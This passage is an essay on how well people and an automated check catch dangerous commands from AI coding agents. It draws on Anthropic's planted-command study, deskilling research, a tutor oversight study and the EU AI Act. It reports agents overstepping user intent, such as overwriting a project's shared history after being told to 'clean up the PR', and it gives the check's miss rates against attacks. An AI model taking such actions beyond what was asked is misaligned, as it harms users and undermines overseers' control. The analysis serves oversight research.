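To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked in a test environment and knew only that they were being evaluated in a coding study, not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, because only the text had changed.

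The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how the two overlapped, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

With so many testers, chance could move their figure by only about two percentage points either way. The software's lead is also too large for ordinary flaws in the study to explain. Developers would have to be more than six times as careful as these testers to match the software.

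Auto mode let 116 commands through, and the testers stopped only six of them. At their usual catch rate, they should have stopped about 16 if their misses were unrelated to the software's. People therefore did worse on the commands the software missed, which is the covariance problem Ghanem described. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the overall catch rate only from 89.0 per cent with auto mode alone to 89.6 per cent.

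People also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, and it is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring it in people supervising agents. But each person saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not report whether it placed the commands at random, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. The rise in missed commands, from 83 to 95 per cent, also matters less than the high rate at the start.

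### How far to believe the 13.6 per cent

The study probably made the testers look worse at overseeing the agent than real users would. The code was not theirs, so they had nothing to lose, and they might reasonably have assumed that breaking things in a test environment was fine. They also knew less than a real user would about what the agent was supposed to do. A shop owner who had asked for a faster checkout page would know at once that the agent should not delete the customer list.

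Nobody had told the testers what to look for, whereas the students in the phone-warning experiment had clear instructions. That difference must explain some of the gap between the students' 87 per cent at the start and the testers' 17 per cent. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

The published results leave out how many safe commands the testers refused. Without that figure, readers cannot know whether the testers were unable to tell dangerous commands from safe ones or had stopped reading them.

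Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment in an article that announced auto mode as the default, and the same article says that teams and businesses using the mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. The company chose the commands, the comparison and what to publish. This is a reason to want somebody else to repeat the study, preferably with people's own projects, but a weak reason to think that careful review would have beaten the software, since Anthropic would have had to distort the result very badly for that to be true.

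Evidence from real use points the same way but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions, and users had chosen their own mode. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so the comparison across all sessions could be quite different if the systems flagged a larger share of one group's sessions than the other's.

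The check's own catch rate varies with the test.

| Dangerous actions | Share the check caught |
|---|---|
| 1,053 planted commands | 89% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside (earlier version) | 94% |
| Attacks devised by Apollo Research, a testing company, after Anthropic had strengthened the check | 93% |
| 52 real cases in which Claude went further than the user wanted (earlier version) | 83% |

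The last row is the smallest sample but the most realistic. It also suggests that human oversight adds something. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so people had recognised all of these actions as wrong, and the check would have let about nine of them through.

### What human review is still for

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the agent took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. These misses suggest that software can detect a dangerous action, but that the user is the best person to ask whether they meant to allow it.

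So the developer's attention is most useful for questions about what he wants. He can judge a plan, settle an ambiguity, and decide in advance which servers the agent may touch and which actions it must never take. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and wrote in its earlier account of auto mode that the check is not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of such changes. The planted-command study measured what people do at an ordinary prompt, not during careful review.

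It would help if agents asked for approval less often. Anthropic's February study estimated that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions on its public service were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The later study of coding sessions found about four turns in a typical session and around ten actions in each turn. If the same share of those actions were irreversible, an agent that asked only before irreversible steps would ask about once every three sessions. This figure is rough, because it combines two kinds of use and because an AI model estimated the 0.8 per cent. But a person could read such infrequent prompts with some care, and would have little chance to get used to them.

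Some evidence suggests that what the person knows also matters. In Anthropic's study of expertise, sessions by apparent novices ended in verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for people at the intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up in 19 per cent of cases and everyone else in 5 to 7 per cent. Familiarity with the subject mattered more than a career in programming. However, the measures of expertise and success overlap somewhat. A model rated expertise partly by what users asked the agent to verify, and it counted passing tests as evidence of success, so a user who asked for tests could score well on both.

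### Whether supervising an agent wears away the skill it needs

If knowledge is what people contribute, losing it through supervision would be a problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this happens, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's irony of automation to agents, arguing that each piece of work an agent takes over leaves the person less able to review the next.

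AI agents add a second feedback loop because developers train them partly on human approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward agents for confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer's job even harder.

The argument is plausible, and it draws on a large literature. But its parts rest on very different kinds of evidence.

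| Claim | Main support | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| People lose skills after working with AI | A study of doctors performing colonoscopies | Measured, but observational and not about agents |
| Writing with AI reduces connectivity in the brain | Recordings of brain activity during essay writing | Measured, but during the task, so it need not mean lasting harm |
| Developers take shortcuts in review | Interviews with developers | Shows that shortcuts exist, but not how many errors they let through |
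| Supervising agents is numbing | A blog post and an anonymous post on Reddit | Personal experience |
| Bad approvals teach agents to seek easy approval | Reasoning about how training works | No measurement |

The colonoscopy study is the strongest of these. After Polish clinics introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths, doctors working without it found at least one such growth in 22.4 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent before. Other changes at the clinics over the same months may have contributed to the fall, though, and spotting growths is a perceptual skill that might fade faster than knowledge of how a database works.

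None of these studies tracks people who supervise agents over months to test whether they get worse at it. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's experiment happened within single sessions, so a night's sleep might reverse much of it, whereas lost skill would be harder to recover. An employer could test for a longer-term decline by planting errors for the same developers every month and occasionally asking them to do the work unaided.

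Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors, as airports already do by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. Planting errors is safer with software agents than with armed drones, since Anthropic's testers could approve a terrible command without consequence. Mitchell and colleagues also propose regular practice without AI, rotating people between tasks, and watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They warn that such monitoring is also surveillance of workers, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows he is being timed could leave the review window open while doing something else.

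Mitchell and colleagues disagree with Anthropic less than the titles of their publications suggest. Both want automated checks, and both want to save people's attention for decisions that need judgement. But Mitchell and colleagues object that a developer who no longer handles the small decisions may not keep the knowledge needed for the large ones, and Anthropic's figures so far do not rule this out.

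### Eight tutors and a statistics assistant

Some overseers read records of what an AI system has already done. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) is a three-month study of eight university tutors who had this job. An AI assistant helped 159 students with statistics exercises, and each tutor read at least five of its conversations a week and commented on how it had behaved. The assistant is closer to a chatbot than to an agent, but the researchers expect this kind of review to become more common because nobody can watch thousands of interactions live.

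The tutors found the work manageable and dull. They did not know whether their comments changed anything, and for the first two months the comments had no effect. In the ninth week the researchers introduced six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with one another, message a student and receive feedback on their comments. The researchers also used the comments collected so far to rewrite the assistant's instructions.

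The results were mixed. Tutors liked the filter, which let them pick conversations worth reading, and the sharing page gave them a sense of community. But all but one of the eight rated the work as no more sociable than before, or less so. Seven felt more competent but still doubted that their comments mattered. Eight people using the new features for about three weeks is too little evidence for firm conclusions. The study also recorded how the tutors felt about the work, not how many of the assistant's errors they found.

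Its most useful finding is that the tutors had no agreed standard for how the assistant should behave, a problem no screen could fix. One tutor noticed that he had treated a behavior as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. The share of errors that overseers catch can't be measured until somebody decides what counts as an error, and Faas and colleagues argue that this decision belongs to the people who run the system. The drone operator is better off in this respect if her rules of engagement are clear.

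An earlier study by Faas and colleagues uses four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sarah Sterz and others. Overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own attention, and the motivation to do the job properly. The tutors had little power and doubtful motivation. A developer responding to a sixtieth prompt has ample power to intervene but little attention left.

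### What carries over from robots

The lessons about attention apply best to overseeing AI agents. Drone operators, phone users and software testers all face a stream of mostly harmless requests, and there is no reason to expect programmers to stay more attentive than they do. The ways of measuring oversight also apply. An agent's approval rate, like a drone pilot's flying score, is a poor measure of whether anyone would notice a mistake.

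The evidence on gamepads hardly applies to coding agents, which have no physical controls to learn. Their familiar features are the chat window and everyday language. A typed request, like a spoken order to a group of drones, leaves out details that the software has to fill in.

Agents' actions are also far more varied. The drone operator compares pictures of trucks with other pictures of trucks, while the developer may see a file search, a payment test and a change to a server's security settings within a minute, some of them in commands he could not have written. Careful checking therefore takes the developer more effort and is less likely to reveal the error.

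But software can check these actions unusually well because they are text, and auto mode receives the exact command before it runs. A second program checking a mortar label would have to use the same grainy picture as the first, and if pipes and tubes look the same in that picture, neither program can tell them apart. So the 89 per cent figure doesn't indicate how well software would catch wrong targets.

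Many of an agent's actions can be undone, which is why auto mode allows edits to a project. A missed error then takes an afternoon to fix, provided that somebody notices it. Other errors are permanent. A developer can restore a deleted file from a backup, but if the agent publishes a password, he can't make it secret again. Developers also usually have more time to decide than someone responding to a missile, because most software can wait until they have read the prompt.

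Finally, the overseer of an agent is usually also its user. He knows what he asked for better than any outside reviewer, and his own data is often at risk. But he also wants the job finished, and every refusal delays it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations give oversight to someone who does not benefit from the result. That person would be more willing to refuse but, like the hired testers, would know less about what the user meant. For a costly or irreversible action, it may be worth asking both for approval.

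### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. Overseers must be able to interpret a system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Providers must also design these systems so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias.

The EU AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it does not help the drone operator. Most coding agents are not high-risk systems under the Act either, though an AI system that grades students can be. The duties for high-risk systems have not yet begun. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

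Anthropic argues against rules that would make people approve every action, because they would add friction without necessarily adding safety. The company has an obvious interest in avoiding such rules, but its planted-command experiment supports the point, and Article 14 does not require approval of every step. Like the Pentagon's directive, Article 14 also doesn't set a minimum share of problems that reviewers must catch, so a provider could explain automation bias in the manual and still have reviewers who miss most problems.
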